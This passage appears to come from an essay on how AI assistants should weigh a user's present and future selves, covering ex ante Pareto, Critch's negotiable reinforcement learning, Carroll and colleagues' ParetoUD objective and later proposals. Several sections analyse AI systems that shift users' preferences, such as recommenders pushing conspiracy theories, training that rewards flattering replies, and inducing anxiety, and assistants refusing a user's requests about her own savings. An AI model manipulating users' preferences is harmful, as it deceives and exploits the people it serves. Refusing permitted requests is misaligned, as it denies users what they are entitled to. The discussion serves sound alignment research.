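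The best defence of ex ante Pareto is that Teresa could justify choosing the second medicine to each child. She could say that she had weighed his chances just as a guardian concerned only with his interests would have, and had done her best for him with what she knew. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that a guardian's approval matters little when it depends on ignorance. If Teresa knew that Bill would lose, she couldn't justify the second medicine to him by saying that his guardian didn't know. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve are more willing to accept the defence when each person has asked the decision-maker to promote his expected interests.

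Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument doesn't count against the savings plan. With full information, an assistant would help with the withdrawal if the business was going to succeed and might refuse if it was going to fail. No single choice is best in both cases, so the principle of full information doesn't determine what the assistant should do. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say the same about any decision that affects only one person, and Korsgaard would see this as such a decision.

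A closer parallel would be a choice between a steady income and a fund that pays well in either her forties or her sixties and badly in the other decade. If we reuse the children's scores, each self expects 0.825 from the fund and 0.8 from the steady income. Someone who gives priority to the worse decade would choose the steady income in both states, which violates the ex ante Pareto principle. But someone who thinks a good decade can make up for a bad one might add the scores, getting 1.65 for the fund and 1.6 for the steady income, and choose the fund in both states. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve refuse to add Adam's and Bill's scores because Adam and Bill are separate people. Their argument therefore applies to one person's selves only if those selves are separate in the same way, which Parfit's critics deny.

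The defence also carries over only in part. An assistant is the agent of the woman at 30, but the woman at 60 hasn't asked it for anything. However, Teresa owns the medicine, so Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve can say that she doesn't violate anyone's autonomy by overriding a preference, whereas the assistant doesn't own the savings. If the assistant refused to help, the woman would still be free to withdraw the money, but her wish has more weight than the children's prospects had with Teresa because it concerns something she has a right to decide.

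Someone might also defend the gamble as fair, since each child had the same chance. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow that this could be enough to justify the gamble if equal chances matter in themselves. One objection is that a person who values equal chances should keep tossing the coin, because the chances stop being equal each time it lands. Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations* (2010) reports the answer that one fair toss in the past is enough. That would mean telling the woman at 60 that she had her chance thirty years ago. This might show that nobody treated her unfairly, but having had the chance doesn't make her any better off now.

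Ex ante comparisons also depend on how the people involved are described. Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argues that a person's prospects can change with the description, so the principle gives inconsistent results unless acceptable descriptions are limited. For example, Adam expects 0.825 from the second medicine, but "the child who will be worse off" is certain to get 0.65. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* favours a "supervaluationist" reading, on which an option must be better under every acceptable description. The looser reading, on which one description is enough, is equivalent to a version of utilitarianism.

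A name seems a natural way to describe a person, but it is less clear how to describe a self. "The woman at 60" can expect +7 from her business, while "the woman at 60 whose business failed" can expect −20. If failure would change her values as much as the police job would change Aneri's, the woman whose business failed and the woman whose business succeeded may be different selves. Counting both as parties turns ex ante agreement into ex post agreement, because each has only one state to consider.

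The same difficulty affects the reflection principle, the principle that people should defer to the beliefs of a trusted future self. If the woman at 30 knew that her better-informed older self would expect house prices to fall, she would have reason to expect it too, and the two selves would have nothing to bet on. But *The reflection principle and the ex ante Pareto principle*, a discussion of a book by Mahtani, examines cases in which someone shouldn't defer to a future self described in a particular way.

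### Giving more weight to the better predictor

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) instead lets each party keep her own beliefs. Two people, companies or countries jointly build a machine to act for them. They want a Pareto optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would give both of them higher expected utility when each judges by her own beliefs.

Such a policy can be lopsided. In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will show a green one. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red, and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Splitting the cake would give each of them 20. Critch proves that if a robot uses fixed weights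 for Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, any policy it follows is worse than this one for at least one of them.

Every Pareto optimal policy changes the weights as the machine makes observations. Each party's weight is multiplied by the probability she gave to what the machine then observed. If party $i$ has weight $w_i$ and gave probability $P_i(o)$ to observation $o$, her new share of the total weight is

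$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,P_i(o)}{\sum_j w_j\,P_j(o)}.$$

Suppose an assistant gives equal weight to the woman at 30 and the woman at 60. The younger self gave a 90 percent chance to a profit in the first year, and the proxy for the older self gave it 30 percent. If the business makes a profit, multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.45 and 0.15, which rescale to new weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The assistant would then favor the younger self in later decisions, such as whether to put the profit into the business or the pension. After a second profitable year with the same predictions, the weights would be 0.9 and 0.1, and after a third the older self would have less than 4 percent of the weight.

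This uses the same algebra as ordinary learning from evidence, but it also makes the machine give more weight to what the better predictor wants, even though predicting sales well doesn't make anyone's interests more important. Critch suggests thinking of the policy as settling a bet, in which Alice accepts less influence if she is wrong in return for more if she is right. Both parties expect to come out ahead, so refusing the bet would forgo a Pareto improvement.

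The cake policy is only a bet by the standards of Gilboa and colleagues, though, because no single probability of red would make both Alice and Bob prefer it to sharing. Alice prefers it only if the probability is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third. Anyone who rejects spurious unanimity can accept Critch's theorem and take it as a reason not to aim for this kind of Pareto optimality. If the parties share their beliefs, they predict every observation equally well and their weights never change. Critch derives this as a special case, reproducing an older result by the economist John Harsanyi. An assistant that calculated all the selves' prospects from the same evidence would therefore have no reason to shift weight between them.

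Critch also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already revised their own as far as they want to. Two countries negotiating over a machine might nearly meet these conditions. The woman at 60 can't take part in a negotiation held when she is 30, so a proxy has to estimate her beliefs. If the proxy predicts badly, she loses influence over her own pension through a bet the proxy made without her agreement.

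## A unanimity test for AI systems

Critch's machine gives each party a weight that changes with what the machine observes. Carroll and colleagues, whose 2024 paper contains the story of Alice and her food orders, proposed an objective for AI systems that uses no weights. It is the unanimity test plus a condition that stops a system from doing nothing when every self would prefer it to act. They tried it on small invented cases in which an AI can change what its user wants, and they admit that it often leaves the AI unable to do anything.

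### A decision process in which preferences change

Researchers who train AI systems by reward usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes the state of the world and takes an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and a reward function scores the step. The goal of training is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score over some number of steps, called the horizon. The reward function stays the same throughout.

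Carroll and colleagues add the user's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs, mood and anything else that affects how she scores a step. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. They call the resulting five-part model a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

| Part | What it stands for | In the savings example |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | Situations the world can be in | Savings untouched, partly spent or gone |
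| $\Theta$ | Cognitive states the user can be in | Her outlook at 30 and her outlook at 60 |
| $A$ | Actions open to the AI | Fill in the forms, suggest a quarter, do nothing |
| $\mathcal{T}(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ | The chance of each next situation and outlook | How likely the business is to fail and change her values |
| $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ | The score a user in state θ gives to a step | How each self rates a given year |

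A reward function can score any step, including one that the user lives through in a different cognitive state. A year of running the business therefore gets one score from her outlook at 30 and another from her outlook at 60. Carroll and colleagues argue that making θ part of the state of the world, with a single reward function that depends on it, does not remove the need to decide whose preferences count. The single function either scores each moment by the self who is present, which is already such a decision, or leaves the decision open.

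Each party in this model is an outlook rather than a period of time, so a woman who returns at 58 to exactly the outlook she had at 30 is the same party at both ages.

### The two conditions

The score that one self gives to a whole policy π is the expected sum of her scores over all $H$ steps:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{H-1}\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the score that this self gives to step $t$ when the AI follows π.

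A policy is unambiguously desirable if every reachable reward function rates it at least as high as a policy of always doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

A reward function is reachable if some policy has a chance of producing it, so even selves who will never exist can block a policy. The condition is a form of ex ante agreement, but all the selves use the same transition probabilities, so the house-price plan, which depended on the two selves having opposite beliefs, could not pass it.

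Because doing nothing always meets this condition, Carroll and colleagues add Pareto efficiency and call the combined objective ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficient and unambiguously desirable. In principle, a developer could apply it as follows:

1. List every reward function that some policy could bring about.
2. Work out the expected total that each of them gives to each policy.
3. Remove every policy that any of them scores below doing nothing.
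4. Of the policies left, remove any on which another one is a Pareto improvement.
5. Use any policy that remains.

In the savings example, step 3 rules out emptying the account, because the woman at 60 scores it 2 and scores doing nothing 5. Step 4 rules out doing nothing, because both selves prefer withdrawing a quarter. The assistant should therefore help her withdraw a quarter, whereas under the unanimity test it could also have refused.

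If the number of selves is finite, a single formula can replace the last three steps:

$$\max_\pi \; PE(\pi) + \sum_{\theta} \mathbb{1}\big[EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\big].$$

Here $PE(\pi)$ is 1 if the policy is Pareto efficient and 0 if it isn't, and each term in the sum is 1 if that self does at least as well as under inaction. Withdrawing a quarter scores 3, the maximum with two selves. Emptying the account scores 2, because it is efficient but satisfies only the younger self. Leaving the savings alone also scores 2, because it satisfies both selves but isn't efficient. The formula counts the selves who are no worse off, without comparing how much each gains.

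### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it stops, he goes back to normal. Ordinary Bob scores each step without the theories at 10 and each step with them at −100, even for days when he would be a conspiracy theorist himself. Conspiracy-minded Bob scores a step with the theories at 100 and a step without them at −100. The next table gives each Bob's total for three days.

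| Policy | Ordinary Bob | Conspiracy-minded Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Never show them | 30 | −300 |
| Show them on one day | −80 | −100 |
| Show them every day | −300 | 300 |

Each day of conspiracy theories lowers ordinary Bob's score by 110 compared with inaction, so he blocks every policy that includes any, and only inaction passes the test. Inaction gives conspiracy-minded Bob his lowest possible score, but he can't object that it leaves him worse off than the baseline, because it is the baseline.

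Most people would be happy with that result, but Carroll and colleagues give a second example with exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which she doesn't want while she is tired. Once she has started, she is full of energy and glad of the nudge, and she wants the trainer to nudge her on her tired days too. Tired Diana has the same scores as ordinary Bob, and energised Diana has the same scores as conspiracy-minded Bob, so under ParetoUD the trainer doesn't nudge her.

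If it is right to leave Bob alone and right to nudge Diana, no rule that uses only the scores and probabilities can be right about both. This counts against every general objective, not only ParetoUD. One answer is that the model omits too many relevant facts, such as whether Diana paid for the trainer or whether Bob's new beliefs are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on such omissions, but they doubt that developers could collect everything relevant and express it as rewards. They also think leaving Diana alone is more or less acceptable, since she may have good reasons for wanting that.

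### Two careers, and clickbait

Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI can encourage either career or do nothing, in which case Taylor stays stuck. The undecided Taylor likes both careers equally. The future Taylor who is a cook would rather have become a cook, and the one who is a teacher would rather have become a teacher. All three agree that being stuck is worst.

| Action | Undecided Taylor | Taylor as a cook | Taylor as a teacher |
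|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encourage cooking | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Encourage teaching | 5 | 3 | 8 |

No single action is best for all three selves, but either kind of encouragement leaves each of them better off than inaction. Neither kind is a Pareto improvement on the other, so ParetoUD allows both and rules out only doing nothing. The AI may then choose a career for Taylor arbitrarily, which is an uncomfortable amount of power over something so important. Carroll and colleagues suggest that later work might find a fair way to divide the gains among the selves. They left this out because it could require comparing one self's gains with another's, which ParetoUD does not need to do.

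In a third example, a recommender system can show its user news or clickbait. She prefers clickbait at first, but it disillusions her and she comes to prefer news. News passes the test and clickbait fails, because her disillusioned self would score clickbait lower than news. That self can block clickbait even though she will never exist if the system shows only news.

This result depends on what counts as doing nothing, because a recommender has to show something. Carroll and colleagues treat news as the default because a site ranking items by upvotes would probably show it anyway, though they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, the user who still enjoyed it would block a switch to news.

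Carroll and colleagues list the policies that each of their objectives selects for Bob, Diana, the recommender's user and a man called Derek. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate life as a poet. ParetoUD selects inaction for Bob, Diana and Derek, and news, which is the default, for the recommender's user, so the AI keeps to the baseline in all four examples. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if only inaction passes the test, developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

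The test can also be too permissive, as another of the paper's examples shows. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one unit less than his target, so he drinks one. An AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three units and drinks two. His original self scores two units at 0 and one unit at −1, so he prefers this policy to inaction. The anxious Charlie scores two units at −5, partly because he has missed his new target and partly because he is worried. But if he drank one unit, he would be just as worried and further from his target, so he also prefers two. Because both selves prefer the outcome in which he drinks two units, ParetoUD selects the policy of making him anxious.

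The anxiety doesn't affect the result because it lowers all of the anxious Charlie's scores by the same amount. The test uses only each self's ranking of the policies, so it ignores whether becoming that self is bad. Carroll and colleagues note a related limit of their model, that its reward functions can't directly score a change from one cognitive state to another. They describe the Charlie result as hard to assess. It seems clearly mistaken if Charlie would rather be thirsty than frightened, but he can't express that preference directly in the model.

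### Maximising satisfaction as the user feels it

Of the seven other objectives in the paper, the one that sounds most natural is to maximise the user's satisfaction as she experiences it. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. It scores each step by the self who is present and adds up the results:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

They show that this can select a policy that every self rejects. Suppose a user begins with outlook A, and the AI can either do nothing or influence her. Influence gives her outlook B at the next step, and doing nothing gives her outlook A. Her scores for the two actions are as follows.

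| Action | Outlook A | Outlook B |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 25 |
| Influence her | 0 | 20 |

With either outlook, she prefers the AI to do nothing at every step. Over three steps, however, the highest real-time total comes from influencing her twice and then doing nothing. The first step scores 0 because she still has outlook A. She then has outlook B, so the second step scores 20 and the last scores 25, for a total of 45. If the AI does nothing throughout, she keeps outlook A and the total is 15.

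| Who scores the three steps | Do nothing throughout | Influence twice, then do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The self present at each step | 15 | 45 |
| Outlook A for all three | 15 | 5 |
| Outlook B for all three | 75 | 65 |

Both selves score the influence 10 points lower than inaction, but it raises the real-time total by 30 points. An AI maximising this total would influence her at every step except the last, however long the horizon, because after the last step she has no later step at which to enjoy outlook B.

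The extra points come entirely from outlook B's higher scores for everything. Subtracting 20 from both of its scores leaves its ranking of policies unchanged, but the AI now does best by leaving her alone. Real-time reward therefore requires the scores of different selves to be on one scale, which is the assumption the Pareto criterion was meant to avoid.

Someone could reply that the scores are on one scale, and that the AI has made the user happier by leading her to outlook B. A day scored at 25 may be better than a day scored at 5. Carroll and colleagues consider this reply, but think an AI should respect the person's judgement when all of her selves agree. Their answer is strongest if the selves, when they scored the influence so low, knew how much happier outlook B would make her. If they didn't, their agreement may only show that neither had considered it.

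The incentive to influence the user also grows with the horizon. Carroll and colleagues prove this for cases with two reward functions, no randomness and a change that the AI can cause but nobody can reverse. If the average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, causing the change always scores higher under real-time reward over a long enough horizon. The loss from causing the change occurs once, while the gain recurs at every step. Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't cover him, but his case follows a similar pattern. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout gives totals of −100, 0 and 100 over one, two and three days, against 10, 20 and 30 for leaving him alone, so influencing him scores higher once the horizon reaches three days.

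### How the other objectives choose

The next table compares all eight objectives on three of the examples. Bob starts as his ordinary self, Derek starts ambitious, and the recommender's user hasn't yet seen any clickbait.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek | News or clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Whoever is present at each step | Show him conspiracies | Leave him alone | News until the last step |
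| Final reward | The self at the end | Show him conspiracies | Push him until the last step | News |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Leave him alone | Push him | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | The selves who would have existed without the AI | Leave him alone | Push him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Whoever is present, if the AI doesn't alter how preferences develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
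| Myopic reward | Whoever is present, for one step only | Leave him alone | Push him | Clickbait until she is disillusioned |
| Privileged reward | One self whom the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable self, against inaction | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

Carroll and colleagues argue that developers already use several of these objectives without meaning to. Training a recommender system over many steps to maximise clicks is close to optimising real-time reward, because users click according to what they want at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its replies resembles optimising final reward, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. If each reply counts as one step, the same training looks more like optimising myopic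 reward.

An AI that judges by the user's initial self can still have a reason to change the user, as Derek's case shows. The ambitious Derek wants to be a poet, so the AI pushes him into a life that he then scores at −10 a step. Using the initial reward can also trap people in the views they start with. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when he met the AI, it would keep him one, and if he somehow recovered, it would convert him again.

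Under final reward, the AI keeps Derek writing poetry until the last step and then stops, apparently so that his ambition has returned by the time he judges the result. He hates nearly all of his time writing poetry, and the self who approves of the result never had to live as a poet.

The constrained objective agrees with ParetoUD on all three examples, but it forbids any change in how the user's preferences develop, even one that every self would welcome. It would leave Charlie alone, which is probably the better result in that case, but the same restriction would defeat the purpose of a therapy chatbot or a tutor, whose users often want to change. According to Carroll and colleagues, ParetoUD is the only one of the eight objectives that can never leave a self worse off than if the system didn't exist.

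### What the test takes for granted

That guarantee holds only if the AI knows every reachable reward function and how each action affects the user's chance of acquiring it. Carroll and colleagues assume this knowledge and point out that the assumption strengthens their negative conclusion, because choosing between the selves remains hard even without uncertainty about them. But the assumption is a serious weakness for an assistant that has to use the test.

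They sketch how a developer might learn the reward functions. The developer would group people who are in the same cognitive state, fit one function to each group, and use past interactions to estimate how people move between groups. This works only if different people can share a cognitive state and change in the same ways, and if the data cover every state that matters. The developer would have to estimate the reward function of the 30-year-old woman's older self from other people's answers, which brings in all the difficulties that Villiger raised.

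A learned reward function would also reflect more than the person's values. Carroll and colleagues define it as whatever the best available learning method infers about how the person would currently score each step. They note that existing methods pick up hunger, temptation and mistaken beliefs. If each of these produces another reward function, the AI needs another self's agreement for each one, and a passing mood can block a policy as effectively as a lasting change of values.

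The test also requires doing nothing to be a meaningful option. An assistant could ignore a request, refuse it or tell the user to ask someone else, and each could lead to a different future. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice, and recommend more caution about influence where defining inaction is especially hard.

Finally, each self judges the whole history. In the notation of the fruit tree example, β and γ are both 1, so a self gives every day the same weight, whether past, present or future. The model can also represent a woman of 60 who cares only about her remaining years, by using a reward function that ignores everything before she turned 60.

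### Letting the last self judge

Kanwal and Tran (2026) give up unanimity in a later proposal, the workshop paper *Constructive Alignment*. They keep the idea that preferences change under an AI's influence but object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction too often. They also say that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, which is true of unambiguous desirability but not of the whole objective, since the objective rules out inaction in Taylor's case. Their worry that the AI would too often do nothing still fits most of the examples.

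In their scheme, the AI maximises an estimate of the user's well-being over the whole period, within limits. One limit is reflective endorsement. At the end of the period, at time $T$, the user looks back on the whole course of events, τ, and her dissatisfaction with it must stay within a tolerance:

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}.$$

Her dissatisfaction is high if she would have preferred some readily available alternative. Under the unanimity test, the woman at 60 can object only if she is worse off than under inaction, but here she can also object to a refusal. If the assistant had left her savings alone, she would score the result at 5, and she would have reason to be dissatisfied because withdrawing a quarter would have given her 6.

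The woman at 30 has no corresponding right to object. Her preferences matter only to the extent that they affect the estimate of well-being or the other limits. The judge also changes with the length of the period. If it were one year, the judge would be the woman at 31. Kanwal and Tran recognise this and mention judging over a span of time as an alternative.

The larger danger is the one that final reward has already illustrated, that the AI can influence who the judge will be. If it shows Bob conspiracy theories for three days, he ends up scoring those days at 300 and has no complaint. Kanwal and Tran try to prevent this with a limit on influence. They compare the preferences that a policy π is expected to produce with those expected under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, and limit the total distance between them:

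$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t], \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B.$$

A second limit caps the distance at any one time, so that the AI can't change someone too abruptly. The AI can still make small or slow changes, which ParetoUD would forbid if a single self objected.

If the baseline is inaction, a limit loose enough to let the trainer nudge Diana could also let the AI convert Bob, because the two changes look the same numerically. Kanwal and Tran allow other baselines, such as a human tutor for an educational system. Diana's AI trainer could be compared with a human trainer, who would nudge her anyway, so the AI's nudges would hardly count as influence. But someone would first have to decide that a human trainer is a suitable comparison for Diana and that a conspiracy theorist is not one for Bob.

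Another of their limits bars the AI from actions expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape the user's preferences. This separates the two cases more directly, because showing Bob false conspiracy theories would break the rule, while encouraging Diana to exercise need not. The rule would also stop the AI from exaggerating the dangers of dehydration to Charlie. It needs no agreement between selves, but it uses information about truth that Carroll and colleagues' reward functions don't separate from preferences. It can't help when an AI changes someone's values without telling her anything false.

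The remaining limits concern conflict between a person's immediate wants and her deeper values, and keeping her options open when the AI is unsure what she wants. Kanwal and Tran describe their scheme as a sketch. They don't fix the distance $d$, the baseline or any of the tolerances, so nobody can yet work out what an assistant would do under it in a particular case.

The tolerance for regret would be especially hard to set for someone like Cheragh, who will regret her choice about the novel either way. If the tolerance is smaller than both regrets, the AI has no permissible policy. ParetoUD always permits at least one policy, even if it is only inaction.

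## How a future self gains a permanent veto, and how to limit it

Doing nothing always passes the unanimity test, and in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples it is the only option that passes. If the woman with the savings asks to empty her account at 30, at 40 and at 50, an older self who would rather have the pension can block the request each time. This could continue all her life because one objector is enough, there is nearly always a later self, and someone who doesn't exist yet can't bargain or withdraw her objection.

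### One objector is enough

Suppose an assistant counts 50 selves, one for each year from 30 to 79, and each has a 95 percent chance of accepting an action, meaning that it leaves her no worse off than the baseline. If their answers are independent, the chance that all 50 accept is

$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.077,$$

or about 8 percent. To bring it back up to 95 percent, each self would have to accept with a probability of about 99.9 percent.

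Independence is too pessimistic, since the woman at 61 will want much the same things as the woman at 60. If the answers are perfectly correlated, either everyone accepts or nobody does, and the chance of unanimity is 95 percent. For the cases in between, suppose that with probability $\rho$ all the selves share one answer, and that otherwise each answers independently. The chance of unanimity is then

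$$0.95\rho + 0.077(1-\rho),$$

which is about 51 percent when $\rho$ is one half.

The reason for the objections therefore matters more than the number of selves. If the woman comes to prefer security at 45, her selves from then on will mostly agree, and counting them by the year changes little. But if the objections come from passing moods or errors in the proxy, they may be close to independent. A proxy that wrongly reports an objection 5 percent of the time, independently for each self, would block 92 percent of the actions that all 50 selves would have accepted. In the kidney study, people departed from their usual answers at least 5 percent of the time.

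One remedy is to count fewer selves. Carroll and colleagues mention a rule that Pettigrew proposed in 2022 for nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. Under his rule, the person should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. With only two judges, the chance that both accept is at least 90 percent, even if their answers are independent. Carroll and colleagues say their own test generalises this rule to policies with many steps, but the test also lets every reachable self object, instead of only two.

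### There is always a later self

A future self's veto may never expire, because there may always be a later self to object. Suppose a woman has £90,000 in savings and wants to spend £30,000 at each of the ages 30, 60 and 75. Each self cares only about what she can spend herself. At 30 the assistant refuses, because spending now would leave less for later. At 60 it refuses again, because spending would leave less for the woman at 75. If she reaches 75 and the assistant expects no later self, she can spend all £90,000. If it expects her to reach 85, she has to wait again, and she may die without having spent anything. When the test requires agreement in every state, the assistant must refuse even if there is only a chance that she will live to 85.

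The assistant goes wrong by judging each request separately. It refuses the woman at 30 because it assumes she will be free to spend the money at 60, but when she is 60 it refuses her again. If the real alternative is that she never spends any of the money, a plan that gives £30,000 to each of her three selves makes all of them better off and passes the Pareto test. An assistant should therefore include the refusals it expects to make later in the baseline.

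This doesn't help when a later self really would receive the money. If the assistant would let the woman at 75 have all £90,000, the plan takes £60,000 from her and she blocks it. She might not object if she also cared about what she did when she was younger, but the assistant can't count on that.

### An absent self cannot bargain

People who are alive at the same time can often negotiate over a veto. A homeowner who can stop her neighbour's extension may agree to it in return for money or a lower roof. The woman at 60 might give up her veto for a share of the profits, but nobody can make her the offer in time. She also can't consider arguments for giving it up, or correct the proxy if it overstates her caution.

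The economist Glen Whitman thinks that a person's present and future selves can bargain with each other. In *Against the New Paternalism* (2006), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, he argues against taxes on things like cigarettes and fatty food. Supporters of these taxes say that smokers and overeaters harm their future selves, much as a factory's smoke harms its neighbours. Whitman replies with an argument that Ronald Coase made about factories in 1960. If bargaining is easy enough, the neighbours can pay the factory to stop, so a government may not need to step in.

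Whitman describes three kinds of bargain within a person. In one, which he takes from the psychologist George Ainslie, a dieter believes that a single exception will lead to many more. She therefore sees today's cake as a choice between the whole diet and no diet, and gives it up. In another, a gambler sets up a separate gambling fund, which limits his losses but lets him play without worrying. In the third, someone buys a CD instead of fried chicken, so her present self gets music in place of food and her future self gives up some money for better health.

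These familiar bargains fit the savings example only partly. The dieter keeps to her rule because she will face the same choice tomorrow, whereas the woman can empty her account only once. Whitman notes that agreements between selves tend to break down when their dealings are about to end. He also argues that selves can't easily deceive each other, since they have access to the same mind. That may be true of the short-term and long-term interests a person has today, but not of the same woman at 30 and at 60, because the older self has had thirty years of experiences that the younger one knows nothing about.

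The gambling fund is more useful. The woman could decide at 25 that up to a quarter of her savings may go into ventures and that the rest is for her old age. At 30 she could withdraw the quarter without anyone having to estimate what she will want at 60. She would still have decided on behalf of both her present and future selves, but at least she would have done so before she had a particular business in mind.

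An assistant that ignores arrangements like this may protect the later self twice. Whitman gives the example of a snack cake that is worth $5 to the eater now and does her $4 of harm later. Her future self would pay at most $4 to stop her, so she eats it, which is the right result on these figures. A $1.50 tax cuts the cake's value to her to $3.50. Her future self can now stop her by offering $3.75, and she gives up a cake that was worth eating. Similarly, a woman who has already set aside a generous reserve may take too few risks if her assistant adds its own margin of safety. Whitman's dollar amounts compare one self's gain with another's loss, which the unanimity test avoids, but the danger of correcting twice doesn't depend on the exact amounts.

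### The baseline decides who holds the veto

So far the baseline has been inaction. Someone could reasonably say that the savings belong to the woman and she is entitled to have her request carried out. The baseline would then be what happens if the assistant helps. The next table uses the scores from the original savings example.

| Baseline | Proposed departure | Self at 30 | Self at 60 | Who blocks it |
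|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings stay where they are | Empty the account | 4 to 10 | 5 to 2 | Self at 60 |
| Assistant grants the request | Refuse | 10 to 4 | 2 to 5 | Self at 30 |
| Assistant grants the request | Offer only a quarter | 10 to 7 | 2 to 6 | Self at 30 |

Whenever two selves rank a pair of options in opposite ways, neither option passes the unanimity test against the other, so whichever one is the baseline wins. The baseline changes here only because of what the woman is entitled to, not because of a new fact such as her ability to empty the account on the provider's website. The test therefore can't justify a refusal to someone who thinks the refusal itself needs justifying.

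Whitman takes the same idea from Coase, who argued that harm of this kind is reciprocal. Aircraft noise harms people who live near an airport, but restricting flights harms the airport and its passengers. In the same way, a smoker harms his later self, and a long-term planner who flushes the cigarettes harms the smoker. Whitman says this evidence would equally support taxing weight-loss clinics. He points out that misers and workaholics sacrifice the present too much, though people who worry about self-control rarely mention them.

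Time inconsistency doesn't show which self to side with either. An adviser could make the woman with the fruit tree consistent by getting her to wait for every fruit to ripen. But Whitman observes that people in such cases would be just as consistent if they always took the smaller, earlier reward.

*Internalities and Paternalism* (Rasmusen 2012) gives an example with larger stakes. A later self would pay $20,000 for an earlier self to give up a vice that the earlier self values at $5,000. The Pareto criterion still doesn't count a ban as an improvement, because the ban hurts the earlier self. If the ban were already in force, lifting it wouldn't count as an improvement either, because that would hurt the later self. The amounts don't matter unless one self can compensate the other.

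Coase's answer was to avoid the more serious harm, which means weighing one party's loss against the other's. Whitman also uses Coase's point that either party may be able to avoid the harm, which helps without any weighing. People who live near a dusty cement works can move their washing indoors, and someone who eats badly can exercise more later. The woman who loses her savings could put more aside in her forties or work until she is 63. An assistant that assumes she will do nothing for thirty years will exaggerate her loss at 60, and may attribute to her an objection she wouldn't have.

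For a request about the user's own money, starting from her entitlement seems more reasonable than starting from inaction. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill (1859) held that a person isn't accountable to society for conduct that concerns only her own interests. But that baseline lets the woman at 30 veto any refusal, and the test gives the woman at 60 no protection, so any protection she gets has to come from another rule.

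### When an earlier self binds a later one

In the story by Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks for fast food after telling her assistant to refuse such requests. If the baseline is that no food arrives, the earlier Alice blocks the order, but if the baseline is that the assistant places whatever orders it receives, the later Alice blocks the refusal.

The instruction makes no difference to either result. The earlier Alice would have blocked the order even if she had said nothing, as long as she disliked the idea of eating fast food later. Under the unanimity test, the instruction is only evidence of what she wanted. Most people would think it matters much more than that, because she was trying to settle the question in advance.

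One way to give Alice's instruction force is to let her earliest self decide. Rasmusen calls this the precommitment criterion and says that it makes the first self a dictator over the others. He finds it attractive when people judge best well in advance, as someone might if he had to decide whether to smoke a year before he could start. But he also imagines a man who commits to climbing Mount Everest without oxygen next year so he can boast about it at a party tonight. Here the earlier self is the one giving in to temptation. Because the earlier decision isn't always the more sensible one, an assistant would need to know what state Alice was in when she gave her instruction. She had health problems and was presumably not hungry, which counts in the instruction's favour.

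Loyalty to an early self can also trap someone, as it would Bob if he were already a conspiracy theorist when he met the AI. Carroll and colleagues add that asking him again later may not help, because by then he may want to stay as he is.

People sometimes bind themselves against a state they have been in before. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be released. In psychiatry, a Ulysses contract is an agreement in which a patient, while well, authorises treatment during a future episode of illness even if she refuses it then. If the baseline is no treatment, the unanimity test lets the patient veto treatment during the episode. Pettigrew's rule for nudges would allow the treatment as long as she endorses it both when she signs and after she recovers.

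Her second endorsement is unusually easy to predict, because she may have already recovered from several episodes and can report how she felt about being treated. The woman of 30 has no such experience to report, because she has never been 60. Alice is in between, since she has probably regretted a takeaway before but may have changed her mind about how much her diet matters.

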